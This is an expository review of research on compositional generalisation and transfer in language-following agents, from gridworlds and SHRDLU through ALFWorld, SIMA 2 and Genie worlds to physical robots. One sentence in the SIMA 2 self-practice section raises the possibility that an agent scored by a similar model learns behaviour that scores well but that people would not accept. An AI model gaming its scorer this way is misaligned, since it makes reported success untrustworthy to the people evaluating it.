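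Language could also have caused the generalisation, since regular phrases might teach an agent to divide the world into colours and shapes. The researchers tested this in a gridworld where agents had to collect objects of one kind. Some agents received an instruction telling them which kind was correct, while others had to find out from the first reward. Once both groups had trained long enough, the agents without instructions generalised to new colour-shape combinations about as well as those with instructions.

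### Five runs and two worlds

Each score in this comparison is an average of five runs. On the putting task, Hill and colleagues report that the difference between the gridworld and the 3D room is significant at p < 0.005. That is true only for a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the 3D room can't be worse. The ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.008, which is still good evidence that the two worlds differ.

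The effect of the egocentric view is less certain. The estimated gain is 0.20, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 0 to 0.40. The result with the whole room in view is firmer, because all five runs were close to 0.64.

The bigger problem is that the group compared only two worlds on this task, and more runs would not solve it. Five runs show how much the result depends on the network's random starting numbers, but not whether richer worlds are better in general. Similarly, measuring two schools, however carefully, would not show whether large schools are better than small ones. Both worlds were also synthetic. The researchers concede that even their 3D room is far simpler and more regular than reality, and that the technology of the time kept them from testing anything richer.

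Fitting the task to the grid also affected the result. In the same 3D room, the agent scored over 90% when it practised the putting task with about 20 objects, but 63% when it practised with three. This drop is larger than the gap of 23 percentage points between the two worlds, so the number of objects may well matter more than the kind of world, although the two tasks also differ in other ways (the three-object version has no tray, for example).

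### More words in the same world

The negation experiment varied only the words and objects and kept the world the same. The agent stood in the 3D room with two objects and received an instruction such as "find a box" or "find not a box". It learned positive instructions for every object but negative ones for only some, and was then tested on negative instructions for the rest.

After training on negative instructions with six objects, the agent scored 0.40, worse than guessing. When told to find something other than a racket, it tended to go to the racket. The researchers suspect that it had learned "not a book" as a list of the other five training objects. The score rose to 0.60 with 40 objects and 0.78 with 100. The simulated world was the same in all three cases, so a rich world was not enough by itself for the agent to learn the meaning of "not".

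However, a hundred objects may not be necessary. *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2020) came closest to repeating this experiment, using gridworlds. It also placed the agent between two objects, one rewarded and one penalised, and compared the reward the agent collected when the instruction pointed to the rewarded object with the reward it collected when the instruction pointed to the penalised one. An agent that understands the instruction should collect much more in the first case.

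After training on six negated objects, a network whose visual filters matched the squares of the grid earned a reward of 2.01 with correct instructions and 0.41 with misleading ones. The type of vision network used in the 3D room earned about 3 in both cases, so the instructions were not affecting its behaviour. After training on 20 objects, however, this second network earned 5.05 with correct instructions and 0.20 with misleading ones.

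León and colleagues attribute this success to a validation set, a third group of objects used only to choose which saved version of the network to test. Without one, researchers may test a network that has trained for too long and fits its training objects too closely. Part of the need for 100 objects therefore seems to come from the training procedure. The filters that worked with six objects rely on a known square size, which a real street does not provide.

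Adding words to the training data can even solve the "jump" problem in SCAN, which has no simulated world. In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) trained a small transformer that got 3.5% of the "jump" commands right. They then added new verbs that combine with other words exactly as "walk" and "run" do. The score rose to 77.4% when this doubled the training set, and to 99.7% when the set was twenty times its original size. None of the new verbs appeared in the test.

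The number of different verbs mattered more than the number of examples. On SCAN's "around right" test, the score was 73.0% with the doubled training set and 96.1% with a set of the same size that used the wider range of verbs from the twentyfold version. Zhou and colleagues explain that each new verb adds to what a network must store if it memorises commands one by one, but adds almost nothing if it has learned the rule. The gain was much smaller on real questions about geography, where the score on one test rose from 42.4% to 47.9%.

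Rich simulated worlds usually contain more objects and more views of each object, and both can help an agent generalise. But researchers can often add these to a simple world one at a time, while keeping it fast and easy to control.

### Can a simple world hide an ability?

Hill and colleagues end by citing "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large, complex systems have properties one would not find by studying their parts. They suggest that, similarly, a network trained on simple stimuli may fail to develop an ability that it would develop in a rich setting. Ruis and colleagues, by contrast, expected that replacing gSCAN's codes with images would only make the task harder.

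The argument is right that tests in a simple world can lead researchers to underestimate an agent. One network scored 0.40 with one view of a grid and 0.60 with another, so a researcher who tried only the first view would have missed the higher score. The 1.2% on "jump" similarly understated what networks can learn from more varied data. A failure in a simple world is therefore weak evidence that an agent would fail in a rich one.

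But the experiments give little support to the idea that something new emerges once a world is rich enough. The score for negation rose gradually with the number of words, and the improvement in putting came mostly from a change that could also be made in the simple world. A richer stimulus can also make generalisation worse. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) repeats the experiment with letters and digits and reports that FiLM generalised better when the pictures contained fewer objects, while MAC generalised worse.

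The argument also makes it too easy to excuse a failure, because every simulation is simpler than reality and one can always say that the world wasn't rich enough. To test the claim, researchers have to specify what is missing, add it, and see whether the agent improves. A failure that persists after many such changes is stronger evidence of a real difficulty. In gSCAN, three quite different networks almost always failed to walk south-west, which suggests that producing new sequences of actions is itself difficult, at least for networks trained from scratch.

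### Recombination in pretrained models

Language models have since made parts of the original dispute look dated. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a method in which a model splits a long SCAN command into short ones and translates them in turn. Lake and Baroni's best network had scored 20.8% on the test that requires longer action sequences than those in training. The new method solved that test with only 22 worked examples and no further training, although the model had already learned from text how words like "twice" combine with verbs.

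This success has not carried over reliably to models that see and act. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of the debate, describes results for models of images and text as mixed. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), for example, describes a test in which SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, had to pick up a named object. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two during the test, so every object and every region was familiar. Success fell from 44% to 0%. The model no longer even reached reliably for the right object, because it had learned where each object usually was.

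This failure, in a pretrained model that controls a robot arm, is much the same as the one with "jump". Camera images and realistic movement don't prevent it if each object always appears in the same few places. In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise blame a lack of variety in robot data, which lets models link actions to irrelevant features of the scene. Their method guides the model towards what the instruction refers to, without retraining it for each new combination. It raised success on new combinations by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and up to 75 on a real robot. These are maximum gains, but they suggest that the model often had the necessary skill and was applying it to the wrong thing.

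Researchers still study recombination in gridworlds. *FOSSIL* (2025) introduces BabyAI-XGen, a version of BabyAI that lets researchers specify exactly which combinations appear in training and which in the test. The agent sees pictures of the grid from its own position, an egocentric view like the one that helped with the bed task, but without 3D graphics.

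## Does behaviour learned in simple worlds carry over to richer virtual worlds?

A test like BabyAI-XGen shows whether an agent can recombine familiar words within one world, but testing whether it can use those words elsewhere requires a second world. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, the most famous program to converse about a simple world, was never extended to another.

### The blocks world and Dreyfus's objection

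SHRDLU controlled a simulated arm above a table of coloured blocks and pyramids, with a box to put them in. In the dialogue Winograd published in 1972, a user told SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. SHRDLU replied by stating which block it took "it" to mean. It could also explain why it had moved something. When the user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU could build one.

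Winograd had written a small procedure for each ordinary word. "A big red block" started a search for a block recorded as big and red. "Pick up" started a plan, which could first require clearing the top of the block, much as BabyAI's scripted teacher fetches a key before it opens a door. This worked because the program had a complete record of everything on the table. Nobody managed to extend it to a world without such a record, and in a 1986 book with Fernando Flores, Winograd himself argued that programs of this kind don't understand language.

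The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the failure was predictable. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT had recommended "micro-worlds" like the blocks world as a first step, much as physicists begin with frictionless planes. Physicists can add friction later because the simple equations remain part of the fuller account. In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus denied that everyday life divides into self-contained pieces like this. He argued that the world of business, for example, is a variation on the everyday world, and that only someone already at home in the everyday world can make sense of it.

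A user could tell SHRDLU which blocks they owned, and it would then answer questions about their property. Herbert Simon, who was far more optimistic about AI than Dreyfus, remarked that the program only checked whether an object had the label "owned". It had no information about buying, lending or stealing, and adding more blocks to its world would not have supplied any.

Winograd wrote SHRDLU's rules by hand, while later agents learn theirs. A hand-written program needs new rules for every new kind of thing, but a network can go through the same training in a richer world. This is a good defence of the learning method, but it doesn't show that anything learned in the simple world was worth learning, because a network that restarts from random weights keeps none of it. The agent that mastered one room and then two did reuse its old skills, though both rooms belonged to the same world.

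A proper test is to train an agent in one kind of world and move it to another with little or no further training. If Dreyfus was right, the agent should fail to understand a word like "own" in the new world, even if it still understands "red".

### From a text game to rendered rooms

ALFWorld, which Mohit Shridhar and colleagues introduced in 2020, has a text version and a visual version of each household task. In the text version, the agent reads a description of a room and types commands such as "open fridge 1". In the visual version, it must do the same task in a rendered 3D room. The six types of task include heating an object and then putting it somewhere.

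The agent, BUTLER, first learns the text game by copying an expert. In the rendered room, a vision module detects the objects and fills in the description the game would have given. The part trained on text then chooses a command, and a controller turns it into movements. The table gives success rates across all six task types.

| Agent | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested in the text game | 40% | 35% |
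| Trained on text, tested in rendered rooms with perfect recognition and movement | 37% | 26% |
| Trained on text, tested in rendered rooms with its own vision and controller | 19% | 10% |
| The same, with goals that people had written | 8% | 3% |
| Trained on image features instead of text | 10–11% | 5–6% |

In new rooms, BUTLER's success rate fell by 25 percentage points, to 10%, when it moved from text to images. About nine of those points came from differences between the two worlds (in the text game, for instance, an object is never too big for a drawer). The other 16 came from mistakes in recognising objects and moving around. The final success rate is poor, but still higher than that of the agents that learned from images.

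Shridhar's group also compared training in text with training in rendered rooms, giving every agent perfect recognition and movement and 50,000 episodes of practice. In new rooms, the agent trained on text reached 34% and the one trained only in rendered rooms reached 23%. In familiar rooms, the text-trained agent reached 27% and the other 34%. The agent trained in rendered rooms seems to have fitted its behaviour too closely to the rooms it practised in. Text training was also about seven times faster, since it needs no graphics or physics.

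This is evidence that a simpler world can be the better place to learn. But BUTLER mostly carried over knowledge of procedure, such as finding the apple before going to the microwave. The part of BUTLER that learned from text never received images. The vision module, which had learned object names from labelled images, linked the word "apple" to what an apple looks like. ALFWorld therefore shows that plans can transfer between worlds when another component links words to objects.

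Language models have since nearly solved the text version of ALFWorld. In 2023, Noah Shinn and colleagues reported that their agent Reflexion, which writes notes on its failures and tries again, completed 130 of the 134 tasks in new rooms. A high score on this version involves no images and no transfer to a second world.

### From templates to people's wording

BUTLER's success rate fell by more than half when goals written by people replaced the templated ones. People used dozens of verbs and nouns that never appeared in the templates, such as "chill" for "cool". A simulator can use templates to generate the millions of instructions that reinforcement learning needs, but these instructions don't cover all the ways people phrase a goal.

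In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020), Felix Hill and three colleagues trained an agent to find everyday objects in a simulated 3D room and position them relative to other objects. All its training instructions came from templates. To process language, the agent used BERT, a network that Google had already trained on a large collection of text by having it fill in missing words. When the agent was then given instructions from people, it succeeded substantially more often than chance without further training.

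In such a test, a module trained from scratch has little information about the new words. If its training templates always use "lift", the numbers that represent "grab" are still at their random starting values. BERT was trained on text that uses both words in similar sentences, so it represents them with similar numbers, and a policy that has learned to respond to one will tend to respond similarly to the other.

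BERT thus gives an agent ready-made relations between words, which the pencil agent lacked and which are something like the upper half of Harnad's design. These relations are imperfect because words that appear in similar sentences don't always have similar meanings. For example, "left" and "right" appear in much the same sentences, so an agent that relies on BERT may treat them as near-synonyms and put the cup on the wrong side.

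The agent learned to act on a few phrases in the simulated room, and text from outside the simulation extended this ability to the more varied wording people use. The direction of transfer matters for the question about simple worlds, because here knowledge of language was carried into the simulation. A richer template grammar might have covered some of the same wording, but its designers would have had to supply the synonyms themselves.

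### Leaving one game out

Both experiments moved an agent between two versions of much the same tasks. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes a far broader project, which aims to build an agent that can follow any instruction in any 3D world. The motivation came partly from Hill's comparison of a gridworld with a 3D room, which is little support for so large a project, and partly from the success of language models, which suggested that broad training data matters most.

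The first SIMA agent was trained in more than ten worlds, some of them research environments and others commercial games in which the player might fly a spaceship or play as a goat. It received the same picture as a human player and used the same keyboard and mouse, so nobody had to redesign it for a new game. The games ran in real time and did not pause while the agent chose its next action.

To measure transfer, Abi Raad and colleagues left one game out of training at a time and tested the agent on that game. They compared it with a specialist trained only on that game and with an agent that received no instructions. The second comparison is essential because a player would do some of the tasks without being told to. In the space game No Man's Sky, the full agent, which had trained on that game, succeeded on 34% of tasks, compared with 11% for the agent without instructions and 60% for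 people.

Agents carried some skills into games they had never played. They could go down a hill or pick out an object by its colour, and they had learned that clicking the left mouse button usually does something useful. They struggled with anything specific to the new game. In Goat Simulator 3, an agent that had never played the game did about as well as a specialist trained only on that game. But specialists are a fairly weak standard, since the agent trained on all the games beat them by 67% on average.

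SIMA 1 learned language from scratch, though its vision relied partly on pretrained networks. Any language ability it showed in an unseen game must therefore have come from the games it trained on. This makes SIMA 1 better evidence of what an agent can learn from virtual worlds than its much more capable successor.

### SIMA 2 in unseen games

For SIMA 2, Google DeepMind trained a small version of Gemini on seven commercial games and three research environments. Most of the training data were recordings of people playing. In some recordings, the player described the actions afterwards. In others, one person instructed another, as in the Playroom, so the words always came before the action. Descriptions added afterwards are easier to collect, but the player may not have had the stated goal in mind while playing.

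Recorded play contains no reasoning or conversation, so the SIMA Team selected a few good examples and had a larger Gemini model write plausible thoughts and remarks for them. For the reinforcement learning that followed, contractors proposed many of the tasks after exploring a random point in a game, and the team dropped any that a person couldn't finish in time.

In the worlds it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced human players. These tests began from saved positions absent from the training data, but the maps, menus and items were familiar. The time limits also put people at a disadvantage, because some were as short as three seconds and a player who wasn't paying attention at the start would fail.

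The team kept two games, Minecraft and the Viking game ASKA, out of training and used them only for testing. The Minecraft test had 50 tasks from a collection called MineDojo, each with 15 starting configurations. SIMA 2 outscored SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both games. SIMA 1 hardly scored at all. In Minecraft it could do only two of the 50 tasks, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, and in ASKA it could do little more than open the map or pick up something right beside it.

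SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 Minecraft tasks in at least one of the 15 configurations, so this isn't a 52% success rate. The team also tested people who had played video games but never Minecraft or ASKA. On a subset of the tasks, their first attempts succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA.

The SIMA Team concludes that the agent is approaching the level of a person new to the game, but warns against reading much into the comparison, because people tended to run out of time while the agent explored badly. The comparison also holds only for the first few minutes. The team used only the human players' first attempts because, after two or three tasks, the players had learned the rules and layout and no longer counted as beginners.

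One of the ASKA tasks was to find a campfire. SIMA 1 had seen campfires in its training games but couldn't apply the word to one that looked different. It had tied the word to the way particular games draw campfires, although training on many worlds should teach an agent to generalise across such differences. SIMA 2 spotted a likely shape in the distance, walked over and reported that it had found a campfire. Its success may owe more to the photographs and pictures of campfires in Gemini's training data than to a wider choice of games.

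The team also tried SIMA 2 in The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device. None of the training games had such a device. With a person giving instructions, the agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game. It worked out how to use the device partly by reading the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen. This is impressive, but these prompts make the game easier for a model that can read.

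### What the games taught

SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in its language ability, general knowledge and training, among other things, so its higher scores can't show how much the virtual worlds contributed. Their contribution is especially unclear in Minecraft, because so much has been written about the game that a model could have learned from a fan site that mining coal requires a pickaxe.

In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, the SIMA Team ran ordinary Gemini models, without the game training, on the ten training worlds after considerable work on the prompts. The small model that SIMA 2 started from succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. Skill with language and images was clearly not enough to operate a mouse and keyboard in real time.

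Game training was thus necessary, at least for the models of 2025. But this comparison used the training worlds, where SIMA 2 had practised with the same menus and items. The team gives no score for untrained Gemini in ASKA or Minecraft, so we cannot tell how much of SIMA 2's performance in those two games came from playing other games.

Gemini Pro can also improve SIMA 2's performance by giving it instructions. In one demonstration, Pro periodically processed the recent video and wrote instructions for SIMA 2 to carry out. Together they built a campfire from a diagram, and when a user told them to do the opposite of every later instruction, they did. This suggests that knowledge and planning come from pretraining, and that the games mainly teach control.

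Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four copies of a general-purpose Gemini model the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, which ends the game. The agents controlled their characters by writing programs with Mineflayer, a standard library for Minecraft bots, and coordinated through chat and shared memory. No one gave them a plan or assigned them roles. They had iron tools within 14 minutes and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then they had written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

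These agents were not built for Minecraft, and the library let them act without a mouse and keyboard. Their model is also much newer than the one in SIMA 2, so the two results don't isolate a single cause. Still, a model that can finish the whole game through programs evidently knows enough about it. SIMA 2's failures on nearly half of a list of basic Minecraft tasks probably came more from problems with perception and control than from a lack of knowledge. The SIMA Team lists precise control and reliable perception of complex scenes among the agent's weaknesses, along with long tasks and a short memory. The agent was also weak at combat. Hunting a deer in the Viking game Valheim, for example, requires a player to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly.

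Training on games made the model worse at other tasks. SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on mathematics and 19.5% lower on science questions. The team calls this a minor regression, but losing nearly a fifth of the science score seems more than minor. The losses would have been much larger if the team had not mixed ordinary text and images into the training to preserve Gemini's other abilities.

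Researchers could test directly what the worlds contribute by training three copies of one pretrained model for the same number of hours, one on a single game, one on three games and one on seven. If the copy trained on seven games did best in ASKA, the variety of worlds would be the reason. Zhou, Jiang and Bansal's experiment with extra verbs used this design. Using it with commercial games would be expensive, but higher scores alone can't show whether variety helps.

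### Practising in an unseen world

Transfer doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. An agent that succeeds occasionally in a new world can earn rewards there and improve.

SIMA 2 practised in the game ASKA without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed a task that seemed achievable in the current situation. SIMA 2 attempted it, and another Gemini model scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts. It initially passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but passed all of them by the end. Its average score rose above that of people with several hours' experience of the game.

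However, the same kind of model scored the agent in training and in the final evaluation. An agent trained this way may learn behaviour that scores well but that a person would not accept. The SIMA Team adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of videos.

A second experiment provides a better check. After practising on tasks chosen by Gemini, the agent progressed through ASKA under a person's instructions. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. A shelter counts in the game only if the player has gathered the materials and built it, so this result does not depend on a scorer's judgement of a video. The agent had also learned to use ASKA's crafting menu, which is quite unlike those in the training games and which it had failed to use at first.

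By then the agent already had experience of ASKA. The experiment shows that skills from other games, together with Gemini's knowledge, were enough for the agent to start learning there.

### Generated worlds as training grounds

A world model such as Genie 3 can generate as many new places as researchers ask for, whereas a commercial game eventually runs out. Parker-Holder and Fruchter place Genie 3 in a long line of DeepMind research on training agents in simulated environments. SIMA 2, which had trained only on games and research environments, could find its way to named places in Genie 3's photorealistic streets and landscapes. The evidence is a set of examples without success rates, and nearly all the tasks involved navigation.

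The SIMA Team then let the agent practise in generated city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on almost every task, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom. The agent had practised only in cities, so what it learned did transfer to different scenery. But the same model generated both sets of scenes, the controls were the same, and Gemini again scored the attempts, so the change from cities to natural landscapes was smaller than the change from other games to ASKA.

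Behaviour learned in a generated world can also work in the original game. In 2025, Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained an agent called Dreamer 4 inside a learned model of Minecraft, using only recorded play and no practice in the game itself. In the actual game, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts and found diamonds, which take a long chain of steps to reach, in 0.7%. Unlike Genie, this world model covered a single game, and the experiment did not test understanding of human language.

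Hadsell and colleagues announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Google said at the launch that training and testing agents in more lifelike worlds would bring them closer to working in the physical world. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* expresses some scepticism about this claim. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that a scene now stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before, although the Genie 3 announcement gave the earlier figure as "a few minutes". Two minutes is long enough for the average Playroom instruction, which took people 28 seconds, but the shelter task in ASKA took up to an hour.

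Consistency is a difficulty as well as duration. A game engine stores the position and state of every object, so a locked door stays locked while the player is elsewhere. Genie 4 has to generate the door again when the player returns. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects viewers' observations of Google's own demonstrations, including a castle tower that changes from square to round. Google acknowledges that objects can drift in this way. For an agent learning words, this is a more serious problem than poor image quality, because an agent told to "go back to the square tower" can follow the instruction correctly and find a round tower that doesn't match the words.

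The missing record also makes it harder to withhold things from training, as the Playroom researchers did with orange ducks. Genie 4 lets a user add an object by describing it, which looks convenient for setting up tests, but it may also add things nobody requested. Google's prompt for one demonstration specified a motorcyclist without a helmet, but viewers noticed that one appeared on his head during the ride. Researchers who wanted to keep helmets out of an agent's training would have to inspect the generated video.

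Popular AI suggests testing whether such a world is dependable by placing an object behind a wall, walking away, and checking on return that the same object is still there. Repeating this many times would give a failure rate, which a launch video can't provide, and would help researchers judge which instructions they could safely use for training. "Find a red mushroom" requires only that a mushroom be in view, but "bring me the mushroom you saw earlier" requires that the world keep it in place.

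## Does language learned in simulation carry over to a physical robot?

A real building, unlike one generated by Genie 4, stays the same while a robot is elsewhere, but the robot's camera is worse than the simulator's, people walk through its view, and its wheels don't always stop exactly where they should. The sim-to-real gap is the difference in success between a simulation and the matching physical setting. To measure it, researchers need a real place and a simulation of that place, with the same agent following the same instructions in both. Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) built such a pair in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*.

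### An office and its digital copy

The test site was Coda, a 325 m² shared space in an office building, with long corridors, a lift lobby and a lot of reflective glass. The researchers scanned it and loaded the panoramas into the Room-to-Room simulator. Crowd workers then wrote four descriptions of each of 37 routes through the digital copy, with directions such as "Turn left and head toward and past the blue bookcase." Other workers tried to follow these, and the researchers dropped the worst description of each route. People could follow the remaining 111 descriptions 93% of the time.

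The agent had trained only on Room-to-Room, where it succeeded on 49% of instructions in new buildings. The robot was a cheap wheeled model with a laser scanner near the floor and a 360-degree camera at the height of the camera used to scan the Room-to-Room buildings. As in Room-to-Room, the agent had to stop within three metres of the goal to succeed.

| Condition | Success | Change from the row above |
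|---|---|---|
| Simulation, scanning camera | 55.9% | |
| Simulation, robot's camera, agent retrained with varied colours | 52.0% | −3.9 points |
| Robot, with a map prepared in advance | 46.8% | −5.2 points |
| Robot, without a map | 22.5% | −24.3 points |

The researchers measured the loss of 3.9 points by replacing the simulator's original images with photographs the robot's camera took from the same spots. They attribute the loss of 5.2 points mainly to the robot stopping slightly out of position, which slightly changed its view. People in the office during some of the tests may also have contributed. The robot with a map never hit anything or failed to reach a spot it had chosen.

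Each success rate is based on 111 instructions and has a margin of error of about nine points, so the two smaller drops are rough estimates. The 24.3-point drop is too large to be due to chance.

The success rate also understates how much performance drops on the robot, because it doesn't measure whether the agent followed the described path. Path fidelity measures how closely the two paths match (100% is a perfect match). Among successful episodes, it works out to about 82% in the simulation with the robot's camera and 61% on the robot with a map. Some of this difference may come from driving around furniture. But a robot told to go past the blue bookcase has not fully followed the instruction if it reaches the right place by another route.

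### Why the map mattered so much

Room-to-Room uses realistic pictures, but its control is unrealistic because the agent jumps between fixed viewpoints about two metres apart instead of driving. The prepared map of Coda included such viewpoints, so the robot could choose from the same list as the simulated agent.

Without the map, the robot had to produce its own list. Anderson and colleagues built a waypoint model for this, which works as follows:

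1. The laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle across 270 degrees.
2. The camera takes a 360-degree picture, and a pretrained network turns 36 views from it into lists of numbers.
3. A second network combines the two and estimates, for each direction and distance, the probability that a waypoint is there.
4. The robot keeps the most likely waypoints, up to five.
5. The agent compares the view in each of these directions with the instruction, and picks one or decides to stop.
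6. Standard navigation software drives the robot to the chosen waypoint, and the cycle starts again.

So the agent makes the same kind of choice as in the simulator. The second network learned from the viewpoints in the Room-to-Room buildings, with simulated laser readings. In Coda, 29% of its predictions were within half a metre of a real viewpoint and 74% were within a metre and a half. The robot only needed a sensible place to go next, not those particular viewpoints, which are simply where somebody once put a camera.

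Some of the robot's mistakes were more serious than a small error in position. It tried to go down a spiral staircase, and it failed to consider gaps between furniture that were twice its width. It also had to build a new map of obstacles for every instruction, and it hit a table and a chair. It came within three metres of the goal at some point in only 26% of episodes.

This drop is therefore weak evidence about how well the agent understands words. If the list contains no waypoint between the bookshelves, an agent can't go there, no matter how well it understands the phrase "between the bookshelves".

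### Varying the simulation at random

Domain randomisation prepares an agent for differences between simulation and reality by randomly varying colours, lighting or physics during training. The agent can't rely on any one version of the simulation, so reality should look to it like one more variation.

Anderson and colleagues retrained their model with mild variations in the training panoramas, changing brightness, contrast and saturation by up to about 30% and hue by about 1%. Switching to the robot's camera lowered the score by 6.4 points before this retraining and by 3.9 points after it. The 2.5-point improvement is modest, since scores varied by one or two points depending on the day the photographs were taken.

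They chose these amounts by eye, but leaving hue almost unchanged makes sense when an agent is learning language. The instructions for Coda mention 12 colours. If training often turned a blue bookcase green while the instruction still called it blue, the agent would learn to ignore the word.

Later projects vary the simulation far more. *SimVLA* (Baik and Lee, 2026) trained a two-armed mobile robot in simulated kitchens with 80 different mugs in random colours. It also varied the weight and friction of objects, the camera position, and the brightness of the light, from about a third of normal to nearly three times normal. Random colours don't change the meaning of an instruction like "put mug in sink", because it doesn't mention colour.

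*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes MolmoBot, a model for robot arms that trained partly on scenes with two containers that differ only in colour, where the instruction names the colour of the right one. The simulator records every object's colour, so it can change the word whenever it changes the colour. The researchers also randomised the language by rewording instructions and using several names for each object. A program chose names that fitted the target better than anything else on the same surface.

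Random variation works best when it is centred on roughly correct values. Baik and Lee therefore had the real robot make a set of movements and tried the same movements in thousands of simulated copies with different physical settings. Using the best-matching settings reduced the average error in the position of the simulated grippers from 83 millimetres to 13. They didn't test how much each kind of random variation contributed.

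### A robot that steers like a car

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Abeywansa, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of waypoints by using a simulator without fixed viewpoints. The agent has an ordinary forward view and four actions: stop, move forward, turn left and turn right. An average route takes about 56 actions, compared with four to six jumps in Room-to-Room.

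They then moved the agent to a robot that steers like a car and so can't turn on the spot. To adapt the agent, they drove the robot along 20 routes with a joystick and used the recordings to retrain the network's last layer, which converts 512 internal numbers into one of the four actions. They also adjusted the real camera and depth images to look more like simulated ones. This is the reverse of domain randomisation, which changes the training instead. Without these corrections, the robot failed immediately.

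Abeywansa and colleagues report a fall of about 19% in path-weighted success and 12% in path fidelity. Path-weighted success gives less credit for detours:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, lᵢ is the length of the ideal path, and pᵢ is the length of the robot's path. If the robot succeeds but its path is twice the ideal length, the episode counts as half a success.

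The reported falls are relative to the score in simulation, whereas the losses in Coda are in percentage points. The table gives both.

| Robot | Path-weighted success | Path fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Coda, with a map | 53.6 → 43.9 (−9.7 points, or 18%) | 54.9 → 38.5 (−16.4 points, or 30%) |
| Coda, without a map | 53.6 → 21.9 (−31.7 points, or 59%) | 54.9 → 30.0 (−24.9 points, or 45%) |
| Car-like robot, without a map | 32 → 26 (−6 points, or 19%) | 52 → 46 (−6 points, or 12%) |

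The car-like robot seems to have lost much less performance than the Coda robot did without a map, but the comparison is weak. Its simulated score comes from thousands of episodes in other buildings rather than in copies of the rooms it drove through. The physical test had only 18 episodes, apparently in the same six places that supplied the retraining data. If one failed episode had instead been a perfect run, path-weighted success would have been 5.6 points higher, almost the whole of the reported fall. There is also no score for the robot before retraining, so the contribution of the real data is unknown.

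### Robot arms trained in simulation

Picking up a mug adds a different difficulty, because a robot can find the right mug and still knock it over. Since 2025, several groups have reported physical tests of robot arms that follow language instructions. The amount of real robot data used in training varied.

MolmoBot and SimVLA learned from simulated robot data alone. *InternData-A1* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also moved ten selected tasks directly from simulation to real arms. *Demo2Skill* (2026) tested π0.5 after training it on 500 simulated demonstrations per task, but Physical Intelligence had already trained that model on real robots. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) mixed simulated and real demonstrations of closing a drawer.

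| Project | Simulated robot data | Real robot data | Physical success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MolmoB0T* | About 1.5 million demonstrations for this arm | None | 95 of 120 |
| Baik and Lee | About 220,000 recordings | Calibration only | 149 of 380 |
| Tian and colleagues | Demonstrations of ten selected tasks | None | Over 50% on average |
| *Demo2Skill* | 500 demonstrations per task | In the pretrained model | 19 of 33 |
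| *RLinf-VLA* | 1,000 demonstrations, then practice | 20 demonstrations | 8 of 10 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods by these scores. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports a score of 35% on tasks like lifting a banana for a model that generates both video and actions. The model's training demonstrations were all synthetic.

MolmoBot's 79% success rate is the most striking result. In the same trials, π0.5 succeeded only 39% of the time, despite being trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data. A second comparison shows that much of MolmoBot's success came from the simulated data. A network with the same design as the older π0, trained on that simulated data, succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 9% for π0 itself.

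However, part of MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 comes from the camera's position. π0.5 had trained mostly with a view over the robot's shoulder. In the kitchen, where the camera had that view, MolmoBot succeeded in 21 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 19.

The kitchen trials also raise doubts about how well MolmoBot follows words. It succeeded in 21 of 24 trials of putting an object in the brown bowl, but the only other thing on the table was apparently a black bowl. When it had to find the mug among four objects, it failed all six times. In a workroom with several objects on the table, however, it succeeded in 27 of 30 trials with instructions such as "put the copper mug on the light blue tray". It also succeeded in all six cluttered trials in a bedroom. So it can often use the words to choose between objects, but not dependably.

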